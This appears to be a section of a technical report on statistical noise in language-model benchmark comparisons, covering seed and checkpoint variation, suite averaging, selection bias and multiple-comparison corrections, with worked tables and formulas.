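One objection is that everyone uses the same 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions, and running the same model on them twice gives practically the same score. If model A answers 20 more of them correctly than model B, then A is certainly better on ARC-Challenge.

The choice of questions adds no sampling error to a claim about only those questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. If a model's answers are deterministic, its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error. Wang gives cases where only the particular questions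 matter, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public, or a set of important open problems.

Architecture papers use a model's score on a benchmark, such as a set of 1,172 school questions from before 2018, as evidence of how the model will do on other questions. The choice of questions is therefore a source of error. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting a random 50 right and the other a random 52. Both would give the same answers if asked again, but the two extra correct answers are no reason to expect the second model to do better on the next 100 questions.

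Benchmark questions are not drawn at random from a larger pool. Miller calls that pool hypothetical and unseen. ARC-Challenge consists of the exam questions that two simple programs got wrong, and HellaSwag's wrong endings are the ones that fooled BERT. The standard error therefore describes how much the score would change with another set of questions made in the same way. It doesn't account for differences between those questions and school science or common sense in general, so the uncertainty about these broader abilities is larger than the formulas indicate.

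## Variation between training runs and checkpoints

A paired test compares two particular models, but researchers can train any number of models with the same architecture. Training again with a different random seed produces a model that answers some questions differently and usually gets a different score. When a comparison uses only one model per architecture, each score is one of many that the architecture could have produced, so part of the gap between the scores is due to chance.

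Retraining a model can change individual answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, more or less independently of each other. Over many questions these changes mostly cancel, and a paired significance test allows for them because its standard error grows with the number of questions on which the two models disagree. But retraining can also produce a model that is better or worse across the whole benchmark, for example because it learned the letter format sooner. With one run per architecture, researchers cannot distinguish such a shift from an effect of the architecture, and adding questions does not help. A lead can therefore be clearly significant on a paired test and still disappear when researchers retrain both models.

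### Initialisation, data order and choice of text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss varied between training runs when the starting parameter values, the order of the training passages, or both changed. Each condition had five runs, each training a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the final loss (the average negative log-likelihood per token) was 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed.

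If the two choices contributed independently, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105. The measured value was 0.0082, barely more than either choice produces alone. This fits earlier findings, cited by the researchers, that a small disturbance can cause most of the variation in a model's final loss. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the models were far smaller than those in architecture papers.

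Researchers who compare architectures often give every model the same passages in the same order. This makes the comparison fairer but probably removes little of the noise. They cannot start the models from the same parameter values, because different architectures have different parameters.

When researchers train on a random part of a larger text collection, the choice of text adds its own variation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports average scores over a suite of tests for models trained on random selections from the web collection FineWeb-Edu. Drawing a new selection gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points at 1.34 billion parameters and 0.45 points at 3.33 billion. Changing only the training seed gave 0.41 and 0.09 points at the same two sizes. Each standard deviation comes from three runs.

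### Repeated runs at three scales

In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu measured seed effects by retraining a standard 1.3B Transformer on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by 3 points on BoolQ, and by 1 to 3 points on most other multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. Tests in which the model writes its answer varied more, by 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both require finding facts in a document. The variation was large whether he changed both the data order and the starting values between runs or only the starting values.

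These figures appear to be the gaps between the best and worst runs. The range of eight draws from a bell curve averages 2.85 standard deviations, so a range of 1 to 3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.35 to 1.05 points.

Madaan and colleagues report standard deviations for their ten 7B models, which were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The table shows the standard deviation across the ten models, averaged over 21 checkpoints. The last column is the standard error from the limited number of questions, calculated from the study's confidence intervals.

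| Benchmark | Mean accuracy | Seed noise (standard deviation, points) | Sampling error (standard error, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| PIQA | 76.9% | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| Social IQA | 46.7% | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| MMLU, letter format | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |

Seed noise is smaller than sampling error on every test except MMLU in letter format. All ten models answered the same questions, so the choice of questions does not add to the differences between them. Madaan and colleagues argue that developers who know the seed noise can make finer decisions than the confidence intervals suggest, but this holds only for claims about these particular questions.

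The letter-format result is an example of a shift across the whole test. The models scored close to chance, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, compared with the 0.37 expected if each had guessed independently on every question. The difference is possibly because a guessing model tends to favour one letter, and the right answers are not spread quite evenly over the four letters. A paired test on two of these models would underestimate how much the gap between them could change with retraining.

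On ARC-Challenge, the gap between two of the runs would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.80, or 1.1 points. This is about the same as the paired error calculated from Kotawala's counts for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on that benchmark, so a paired test may already account for most of the seed noise there. A researcher with one run per architecture cannot tell whether a benchmark behaves like ARC-Challenge or like letter-format MMLU.

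van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied much smaller models. They trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on a 300-billion-token collection of English text. Each seed changed both the starting values and the training passages, because their software shuffles documents before cutting them into passages of fixed length. They describe the resulting accuracies as largely stable.

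The models' individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. From about a tenth of the way through training, the kappa between models with different seeds was about 0.5 on ARC-Easy and SciQ, another set of science questions. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%, so two runs with nearly equal scores can choose different options on more than a third of the questions.

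Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracies more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both were 410M models, and both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. If a baseline had such a run, a new architecture could appear better for that reason alone. Researchers can check for this without extra compute by looking at the loss curve.

It is unclear whether larger models have less seed noise. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, the standard deviation between training seeds fell from 0.41–0.56 points at 1.34 billion parameters to 0.03–0.09 points at 3.33 billion. But these figures are averages over several tests, from three seeds each. Madaan and colleagues' 7B models still varied by 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge alone.

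### "Largely stable" and "dominated by noise"

*PolyPythias* and Part 4.1 seem to reach contradictory conclusions because they compare the noise with different gaps in score. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu writes that results at academic scale are often "dominated by noise and randomness". The largest model in *PolyPythias* has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest, and on the easier tests the larger models consistently score higher. A seed that moves a score by a point does not change that order. On ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, all five sizes score about as well as guessing, so those tests provide little evidence about stability.

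Allen-Zhu compares architectures of equal size, whose scores often differ by two points or less. A standard deviation of 1 point is small next to the 16-point difference on MMLU between the 1.3B and 8B Transformers in Part 4.2, but it is larger than the 0.8-point lead that many papers report. Madaan and colleagues' results largely agree with those in Part 4.1. Their standard deviation of 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge would give an average range of 2.3 points over eight seeds, which is within Part 4.1's 1 to 3 points. The standard deviation of 0.21 points on HellaSwag would give a range of only 0.6 points, consistent with that benchmark's stability in Part 4.1.

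A gap several times the size of the noise can also be clear at this scale. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model benefits from first training on an artificial language of interleaved brackets. At 3 billion parameters, models trained without this stage averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of tests across three seeds, and the extra stage added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the same seeds. Any one of the seeds would have shown the gain on the other tests, but the conclusion about grammar would have depended on which seed was used.

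### Which questions change with the seed

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) measured seed noise by calculating the standard deviation of the model's result between seeds for each question. They used ten checkpoints from each of eight 410M runs in *PolyPythias*.

Part of the difference between benchmarks arises because a right-or-wrong result varies most when the model is right half the time. The 410M model is right about 50% of the time on the HellaSwag questions in the analysis but about 16% of the time on the MMLU ones. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each question's standard deviation by √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the average result on that question. On questions the model usually gets right, they also measured the margin, which is how far the right option's log-likelihood per character exceeds that of the best wrong option.

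| Benchmark | Questions analysed | Seed noise per question | Noise after correction | Margin per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2,029 | 0.261 | 0.615 | 0.003 |
| PIQA | 837 | 0.208 | 0.475 | 0.031 |
| ARC-Challenge | 549 | 0.179 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| MMLU | 13,732 | 0.071 | 0.198 | 0.404 |

The figures are medians. After the correction, HellaSwag is still about three times as noisy as MMLU. Haupt and colleagues attribute this to the small margins between the probabilities of the right ending and the best wrong one. Zellers and colleagues chose HellaSwag's wrong endings because they fooled a model, so the margins are small and a slight change in the probabilities can change the answer.

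This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. On MMLU, questions with smaller margins were clearly noisier (correlation −0.57), but on HellaSwag the correlation was only −0.08. Haupt and colleagues argue that nearly all HellaSwag margins are too small to separate noisy questions from quiet ones. But the correlation would also be near zero if the margins were unrelated to the noise.

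Dividing by length also exaggerates the contrast. A margin of 0.003 per character adds up to 0.3 over a 100-character ending. If the MMLU answers were single letters, which would fit the paper's description of MMLU as a short-form test, their margin of 0.404 per character would be only slightly larger in total. The noise figures probably describe changes in the probability of the right answer rather than in whether the model answered correctly, because 0.071 is below 0.11, the smallest non-zero value that scoring answers as 1 or 0 could produce in this design.

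HellaSwag's total score is nevertheless among the most stable, both in Part 4.1 and in Madaan and colleagues' runs. Haupt and colleagues' ranking leaves out questions that the model almost always got right or almost always got wrong. That rule kept nearly all of MMLU but only about a fifth of HellaSwag. On most HellaSwag questions the model's result rarely changes, and the changes on the rest largely cancel out over 10,042 questions.

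### How many runs a one-point gap takes

If seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, near the upper end of the estimates for small multiple-choice tests, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. Two equally good architectures would differ by more than a point in 48% of comparisons, and an architecture that is truly one point better would score lower in 24% of them.

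Averaging over *n* runs of each architecture reduces the standard deviation of the gap to σ√(2/*n*), where σ is the seed noise. As with questions, 80% power requires a true gap δ of 2.8 times this value. Solving for *n* gives

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ and δ both equal to 1 point, each architecture needs about 16 runs. The table gives the approximate number for other values.

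| Seed noise (points) | True gap of 0.5 points | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (HellaSwag, 7B) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 (PIQA, 7B) | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 (ARC-Challenge, 7B) | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 63 | 16 | 4 |

The small run counts are too low unless the researchers already know the seed noise. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, they need 17 runs per architecture instead of 16, and 6 instead of 4. A single run per architecture is enough only if they have a reliable estimate of the noise from elsewhere. The calculation also applies only to claims about the questions in the test.

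The cost of measuring noise with repeated runs depends heavily on scale. Allen-Zhu puts the cost of an 8B run on a trillion tokens at roughly $100,000, so 16 runs of each of two architectures would cost $3.2 million. At the same price per unit of computation, a 1.3B run on 100 billion tokens costs about $1,700. Thirty-two of them cost about $54,000, roughly half the price of one 8B run, which makes measuring noise affordable for researchers working at the smaller scale.

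Repeated small runs cannot replace large ones, however. Allen-Zhu found that Canon layers gave no clear gain for Transformers at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but improved them consistently with at least ten times as many tokens. The later study also used better data, so the extra tokens may not fully explain the difference. More seeds would have measured the gain at the small scale more precisely, but would not have shown how large it becomes with more training.

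With three runs per architecture and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the smallest gap that researchers can detect with 80% power is about 2.3 points. Three runs are still much better than one, because researchers can spot an outlier and roughly estimate the noise.

### When training stops

The score at the last checkpoint also depends partly on chance, because scores fluctuate during training. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu found that MMLU accuracy moved by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints. On ARC-Challenge, the curves of the plain Transformer and the version with Canon layers crossed repeatedly, and became distinguishable only after he averaged each over five checkpoints. Stopping training slightly earlier or later could have changed the gap between the final scores.

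Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found smaller but still substantial variation on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy ranged over 1.7 points, or 20 of the 1,172 questions, across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1B model. That range over 30 draws corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracks seven Transformers with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and program code and tested with four solved examples in the prompt. Scores rose in the long run but fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, and late in training the answers to many questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong. Over the last fifth of the 13B model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for the overall score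 and 2.9 points for the group of three multiple-choice tests. Part of this variation may be real improvement during that period. Larger models did not fluctuate less than smaller ones.

### Averaging over checkpoints

Researchers usually save many checkpoints anyway, so the easiest remedy is to test several and average their scores, or to average their parameters and test the resulting model. Nishida and colleagues explain that when neighbouring checkpoints have similar parameters, the averaged model's score is approximately the average of their scores. The change in score from one average to the next is then an average of several changes, some of which cancel.

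In their experiments with the 13B model, averaging parameters reduced the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 to 0.4 points in one setting and raised the mean from 47.7% to 48.3%. A majority vote among several checkpoints' answers also made the results more stable. *MaP* (2025) reports a similar effect in a comparison of models trained on mathematics, code or general knowledge. The models' curves often crossed when plotted from single checkpoints, but with merged checkpoints each model stayed clearly ahead on the tests that matched its training data. Merging four to eight checkpoints, saved every 12.5 billion tokens, gave most of the benefit. For a comparison of architectures, averaging scores is simpler because it leaves the trained models unchanged.

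Checkpoint noise can also show which benchmarks have high seed noise. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1B models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. The variation between the last checkpoints of a single run accounted for most of the differences between benchmarks in how much their scores varied between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. The two kinds of noise can still differ in size, so the checkpoint figure cannot simply replace the seed noise in the formula above.

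Averaging removes only checkpoint noise. If *s* is the part of the noise that belongs to the run as a whole and *c* is the part that changes between checkpoints, the average of *k* checkpoints has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{c^2}{k}}$$

If the total noise on ARC-Challenge is 0.8 points, as in the 7B models, and the checkpoint noise is 0.4 points, as in the 1B model, averaging over checkpoints lowers the total to about 0.7 points at best. Detecting a one-point gap would still take about eight runs instead of ten. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different models. Neighbouring checkpoints also share some errors, which makes averaging less effective than the formula suggests.

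Averaging the last checkpoints gives a modest gain in practice. Heineman and colleagues trained one small and one large model on each of 25 data sets, and counted how often the small models ranked a pair of data sets in the same order as the large ones. Averaging raised this agreement from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag and from 94.5% to 94.6% on ARC-Challenge. For an average over 30 tests, agreement rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

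### Comparing whole training curves

A training curve shows whether one model stayed ahead or just happened to lead at the end. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu uses such curves to measure how many tokens a new model saves, by finding when it first reaches the baseline's final MMLU accuracy. The 8B Transformer with Canon layers reached it after about 72% of the tokens, a saving of about 28%.

The first checkpoint to reach a target may do so by chance, so Allen-Zhu recalculated the savings in different ways. Smoothing the 8B curve over up to 15 checkpoints gave estimated savings of 25.5% to 28.1%, and moving the target by a point in either direction gave 26.5% to 33.9%. At 1.3B, where the curves were noisier, moving the target changed the estimate from 20.6% to as much as 46.0%. The method is reasonably stable when the curves are well separated but unreliable when they are close, as they are in most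 disputes over a one-point difference.

Comparing curves guards against an unusually good last checkpoint, but each curve still describes a single run. A model that got a favourable start may stay ahead throughout training, and its curve would look the same as that of a better architecture.

### A learning-rate sweep in place of seeds

The learning-rate sweep in Part 4.2 has two or three runs per model, all with the same seed. They can still serve as repeated runs, because a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the seed noise, so a new learning rate probably changes the outcome about as much as a new seed would. The spread between these runs tends to overstate the seed noise, because it also includes any real effect of the learning rate.

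The sweep is most informative when researchers compare the two architectures at each learning rate separately. The Transformer with Canon layers had the higher average in all eight such pairs, which covered three sizes and two token budgets. If the two designs were equally good and the pairs independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 256. The pairs are not fully independent, since some share their data order, but this is still strong evidence that the layers help in general. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gain at 8B, where there were only two pairs.

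A sweep is misleading when a paper reports only the best result. The highest of two equally good runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above their true mean, and the highest of three is 0.85 above it. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu reports the best score on each test from two learning rates for the Transformer and three for the linear models. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the extra run alone would give the linear models an advantage of about 0.3 points.

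### Scoring probabilities instead of right answers

Another way to get more from a few runs is to use a score that does not jump when an answer changes. Heineman and colleagues tested bits-per-byte, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. They used 150M models to predict the ranking of 1B models trained on the same 25 data sets. Switching from accuracy to bits-per-byte raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 74.3% to 95.3% on HellaSwag and from 83.3% to 95.0% on ARC-Challenge. On PIQA the share barely changed, from 73.3% to 72.7%. The gains on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge are much larger than those from averaging checkpoints.

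The experiment compared data sets, however, and bits-per-byte may be less fair for comparing architectures. A model's bits-per-byte score improves when it assigns a higher probability to the wording of the right answer, even if it considers a wrong answer more probable. Allen-Zhu warns that Mamba-type models often predict text better than others early in training but do poorly on complex reasoning. An architecture could therefore have a better bits-per-byte score than another but lower accuracy, so researchers who use bits-per-byte to reduce noise should also report accuracy.

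## Averaging over several benchmarks

Architecture papers often summarize a comparison as the mean accuracy over a suite of benchmarks. Averaging reduces random error, but it also hides which benchmarks produced the difference between architectures. Researchers can bias the average through their choice of runs, benchmarks and model versions.

### Equal weights, question weights and rescaling

*L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which compares small public models, gives the usual formula for a suite of six tests, where *s*ₜ is the accuracy on test *t*:

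$$\mathrm{Mean}_6 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6} s_t$$

Each of the six main benchmarks counts for one sixth of the average, whatever its size. One more correct answer raises the average by 0.014 points on ARC-Challenge (1,172 questions) and by 0.0012 points on MMLU (14,042 questions), so an ARC-Challenge question counts 12 times as much as an MMLU question. If evaluators instead pooled all 30,737 questions, MMLU and HellaSwag would together make up 78% of the result.

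Whether benchmarks are weighted equally or their questions are pooled can decide which model wins. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) compares a standard Transformer with a rewired one, both with 750 million parameters. The rewired model loses on ARC-Easy, 42.89% to 43.81%, and wins on ARC-Challenge, 26.11% to 24.66%. Averaging the two scores with equal weight puts it 0.27 points ahead. But it answers 22 fewer questions correctly on ARC-Easy and only 17 more on ARC-Challenge, so pooling the questions puts it 0.14 points behind. The paper calls the ARC-Challenge result a clear advantage and attributes it to better multi-hop reasoning. However, both models score close to the 25% chance level on that test, and a gap of 17 questions is less than one standard error.

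Equal weighting also mixes tests with different chance levels. A model that guesses on all six main benchmarks averages 33.3%, because PIQA and WinoGrande have only two options. Rescaling sets chance to zero and a perfect score to one:

$$s' = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

Here *c* is the chance level. The effect is large for weak models. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) reports scores for Multi-Mesh, an experimental architecture, and for a Transformer trained on the same text collection, though not with a matched budget.

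| Benchmark | Multi-Mesh | Transformer | Multi-Mesh, rescaled | Transformer, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 30.8% | 57.8% | 7.7% | 43.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 53.4% | 71.6% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 21.6% | 35.9% | −4.5% | 14.6% |
| PIQA | 63.0% | 72.7% | 25.9% | 45.4% |
| WinoGrande | 49.3% | 58.6% | −1.3% | 17.1% |
| MMLU | 24.0% | 25.3% | −1.4% | 0.4% |
| Average | 40.3% | 53.7% | 10.7% | 30.6% |

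The Transformer's raw average is a third higher than Multi-Mesh's, but its rescaled average is almost three times as high. The rescaled figures also show that Multi-Mesh does no better than guessing on three of the six tests.

A rescaled score is the share of questions a model knows if it guesses at random on the rest. Real models don't guess at random, and tempting wrong answers can push them below chance, as on ARC-Challenge here. When a paper compares two models on the same tests, the chance level cancels out of the gap between them, so rescaling only changes how much weight each test gets in the average. A one-point gap on a two-option test then counts 1.5 times as much as one on a four-option test.

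An average can hide changes in opposite directions, however the benchmarks are weighted. When Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to a 1.3B Mamba2, its average over 13 tests stayed at 58.1%, but its MMLU score fell from 45.4% to 43.1%. The MMLU score stayed below the baseline throughout the second half of training, so the drop was probably real, and small gains on the other tests offset it.

### The sampling error of an average

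If the sampling errors of *k* benchmarks are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the equal-weight average is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \dots + \mathrm{SE}_k^2}$$

The standard errors calculated earlier for the six benchmarks range from 0.42 points for MMLU to 1.46 for ARC-Challenge. They give the average a standard error of 2.52 / 6 = 0.42 points, so it is about as precise as MMLU alone. ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande contain 8% of the questions but contribute 63% of the average's variance. Pooling all the questions would lower the error to 0.28 points, close to the lowest that any weighting can achieve, but the result would mostly reflect MMLU and HellaSwag.

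As a rule of thumb, the paired error of the gap between two models is about the error of one model's score. By this rule, a lead in the six-test average has to exceed about 0.8 points to be statistically significant, and a true lead has to be about 1.2 points for the comparison to detect it 80% of the time. Architecture papers often report leads of 0.8 points, which are right at the threshold for significance.

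Averaging can turn several inconclusive results into a conclusive one. In Kotawala's data, none of Gemma 7B's leads over Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande was clearly significant. Their average is 1.23 points with a paired error of 0.52, so the interval of 0.2 to 2.3 points excludes zero. This result applies only to these two trained models, because the calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

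### Why training noise shrinks less

Sampling errors on different benchmarks are independent because the questions are different. Seed noise need not be, because every score comes from the same trained model. A run that suffered a loss spike, for example, may do worse on all six tests. If each score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

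$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

With σ = 1 point and six benchmarks, the standard deviation of the average is 0.41 points if the scores vary independently and 0.76 if their correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, adding more benchmarks hardly helps. The standard deviation is still 0.73 with 13 benchmarks, and no number of them brings it below about 0.71.

The gap between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, which is 0.58 points without correlation and 1.08 points with it. Two equally good architectures would then differ by more than 0.8 points in 17% of comparisons in the first case and 46% in the second.

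The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and there is little evidence about its true size. Tables from Heineman and colleagues allow a rough estimate for checkpoint noise. In a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, scores on individual multiple-choice tests fluctuated by 0.4% to 3% of their value over the last 30 checkpoints, while a nine-test average fluctuated by 0.6%. The average would have fluctuated by about 0.5% if the tests' fluctuations were independent, and by about 1.3% if they were perfectly correlated. Checkpoint noise therefore seems to be only weakly correlated across tests. Differences between runs may be more strongly correlated, because a run that learned more overall keeps its advantage from one checkpoint to the next. In the FineWeb-Edu experiments described earlier, suite averages had a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points between seeds.

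### The best run, the best tests and the best variant

If researchers train each model two or three times, perhaps at different learning rates, and report the best score on each test, the expected bias is 0.56 standard deviations for two equally good runs and 0.85 for three, as in the learning-rate sweep described earlier. This bias is the same on every benchmark, so averaging does not reduce it. Choosing one run by its average score and reporting all its results causes a smaller bias, because the average varies less than the individual scores. The table gives the expected bias in the suite average for six tests with a seed noise of 1 point each.

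| What the researchers report | Scores independent | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of two runs, chosen for each test | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Best of three runs, chosen for each test | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Best of two runs, chosen by the average | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Best of three runs, chosen by the average | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The bias from picking the best run cancels out of a gap if both architectures had the same number of runs. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu's summary tables use the best learning rate for each test. The linear models had three rates at 1.3B and 3B, while the Transformers had two. If seed noise is 1 point, the third run would add about 0.3 points to the linear models' scores. With Canon layers, GLA5, Allen-Zhu's improved version of gated linear attention, led the Transformer by 0.8 points at 1.3B and 0.4 at 3B, so the extra run could explain a substantial part of both leads. It can't explain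 the 0.3-point lead at 8B, where both had two rates.

Allen-Zhu also publishes every run separately, which allows a stricter comparison. In all four combinations of size and token budget, the worst Transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them, by 0.6 to 1.3 points on the 13-test average. Comparing the worst Canon run with the best baseline run favours the baseline, so the choice of runs can't explain why the Canon models won.

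Choosing which tests to report has a similar effect. Suppose researchers compare two equally good architectures on 13 tests and report only the six on which the new one did best. With a seed noise of 1 point per score, the reported lead would average 1.1 points if scores vary independently across tests and 0.8 points if their correlation is 0.5. Readers can't detect this selection from the published table, but fixing the list of tests before training prevents it.

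Researchers also try many versions of a new design and publish the best. The best score among ten equally good versions is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For the six-test average, that is 0.6 points if the tests are uncorrelated and 1.2 points if their correlation is 0.5, about as large as the leads that papers claim. Researchers can avoid this bias by retraining the chosen version with a new seed and reporting only the new score, which was not used in the selection.

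### Corrections for multiple comparisons

If two models are equally good, comparing them on six independent tests has a 26% chance of showing at least one significant gap at the 5% level. Holm's method, described earlier, keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Chandrahas also includes in the evalci library, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps it marks as significant.

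If six tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030, 0.21 and 0.64, Holm's method accepts only the first gap as significant. The first p-value is below 0.05/6 = 0.0083, but the second is above 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the method stops there. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *i*/6, finds the largest *i* that passes, and accepts every gap up to it. The largest *i* that passes here is 4, since 0.030 is below 0.033, so this method accepts four gaps.

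Holm's method can give gaps of different sizes the same adjusted p-value. In Chandrahas's analysis of MMLU scores, the gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, because the method never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it in the ranking. Readers can use the adjusted value to see whether a gap passed the corrected threshold, but they can learn little from it about that particular pair.

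A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper, and only they know how many there were. The simplest solution is to name the suite average in advance as the main result. It then needs one test and no correction, and the individual benchmarks only show where the gap comes from.

### Which benchmarks separate models reliably

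A benchmark's usefulness also depends on how far apart it places different models. In *Signal and Noise* (August 2025), Heineman and colleagues define signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last checkpoints, each divided by the mean score. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with the agreement between small and large models' rankings of the 25 training data sets described earlier. Signal alone and noise alone predicted this agreement poorly.

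The first two columns of the table come from models that differ only in their training data. The last two compare open models from different developers.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, 1B | Pairs ranked alike by 150M and 1B models | Ratio, open models, 1.5B | Ratio, open models, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0% | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% | 39.8 | 23.9 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% | 14.5 | 3.4 |
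| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3% | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 73.3% | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| Average of 30 tests | 10.0 | 77.0% | 13.9 | 3.7 |

ARC-Easy ranked the data sets more consistently than MMLU, although it has a sixth as many questions. Even a random sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions was more consistent than all of MMLU. The benefit of extra questions generally levelled off after about 1,000. AutoBencher, a machine-generated test with more than 30,000 questions, had more checkpoint noise than 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

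The 30-test average was less consistent than ARC-Easy or MMLU alone. It includes mathematics and programming tests on which 1B models score very low and the ratio is close to 1, so adding tests can make an average worse. Among the open models, HellaSwag by itself had a higher ratio than the average of nine common multiple-choice tests at all four sizes examined, though only slightly at 32B (8.20 versus 8.16).

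These results don't show that ARC-Easy is the best test for comparing architectures. The agreement figure measures whether small and large models give the same ranking on the same test, so a test can have high agreement while measuring a narrow ability. The order of the benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. HellaSwag separates open models far better than ARC-Easy does, but ARC-Easy separates the 25 data sets better. Nobody has repeated the experiment with 25 architectures.

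Heineman and colleagues also ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by the same ratio. The 16 highest-ranked subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and raised the agreement by 2.6 points. The researchers appear to have chosen the subjects and evaluated the subset on the same models, so some of this gain may be selection bias. As evidence that the low-ranked subjects are of poor quality, they report that 10 of the 20 subjects with many faulty questions are among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this evidence is weak.

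### A formula for weighting questions

Haupt and colleagues proposed in May 2026 to weight individual questions by their value to society, the cost of improving on them, and their noise. They model a benchmark as a contract between a designer, who publishes a weighted score, and a laboratory, which spends money to raise it and dislikes risk. For a single question, the best weight is

$$v^* = \frac{x\,w}{x + r\,s}$$

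Here *w* is the social value of better performance, *x* measures how easily the laboratory can improve, *s* is the variance of the result, and *r* is the laboratory's aversion to risk. A question with no noise gets its full value *w*. If *x* is nine times *rs*, the weight is 0.9*w*. After the correction for difficulty described earlier, HellaSwag's questions are about three times as noisy as MMLU's, so their variance is about nine times as large, which would lower a weight of 0.9*w* to about 0.5*w*.

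The researchers estimated value from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they want AI to take over or assist with. They estimated cost from a family of 4B models with different amounts of pretraining and later training. For only 14% of the questions, the cheapest way to improve was pretraining. They have not published final weights, because these depend on the choice of *r* and on whose interests count.

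The formula is meant to steer investment, whereas an architecture comparison aims to detect a difference. Its treatment of noise is relevant to both, but the noise in single questions is a poor guide to how much weight a whole benchmark should get. HellaSwag's total score, for example, is stable even though its questions are noisy. The full version of the formula accounts for this with the covariances between questions, which the study does not estimate.

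### Auditing a 2026 results table

*Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a mechanism called ReFlux to existing Transformers. ReFlux takes what the deeper layers have added to the model's internal representation of the text and feeds it back to earlier layers. A small network, the router, determines which layers to connect and how strongly. The original model's parameters stay frozen while the router is trained. The strongest version runs the model twice, which doubles the computation.

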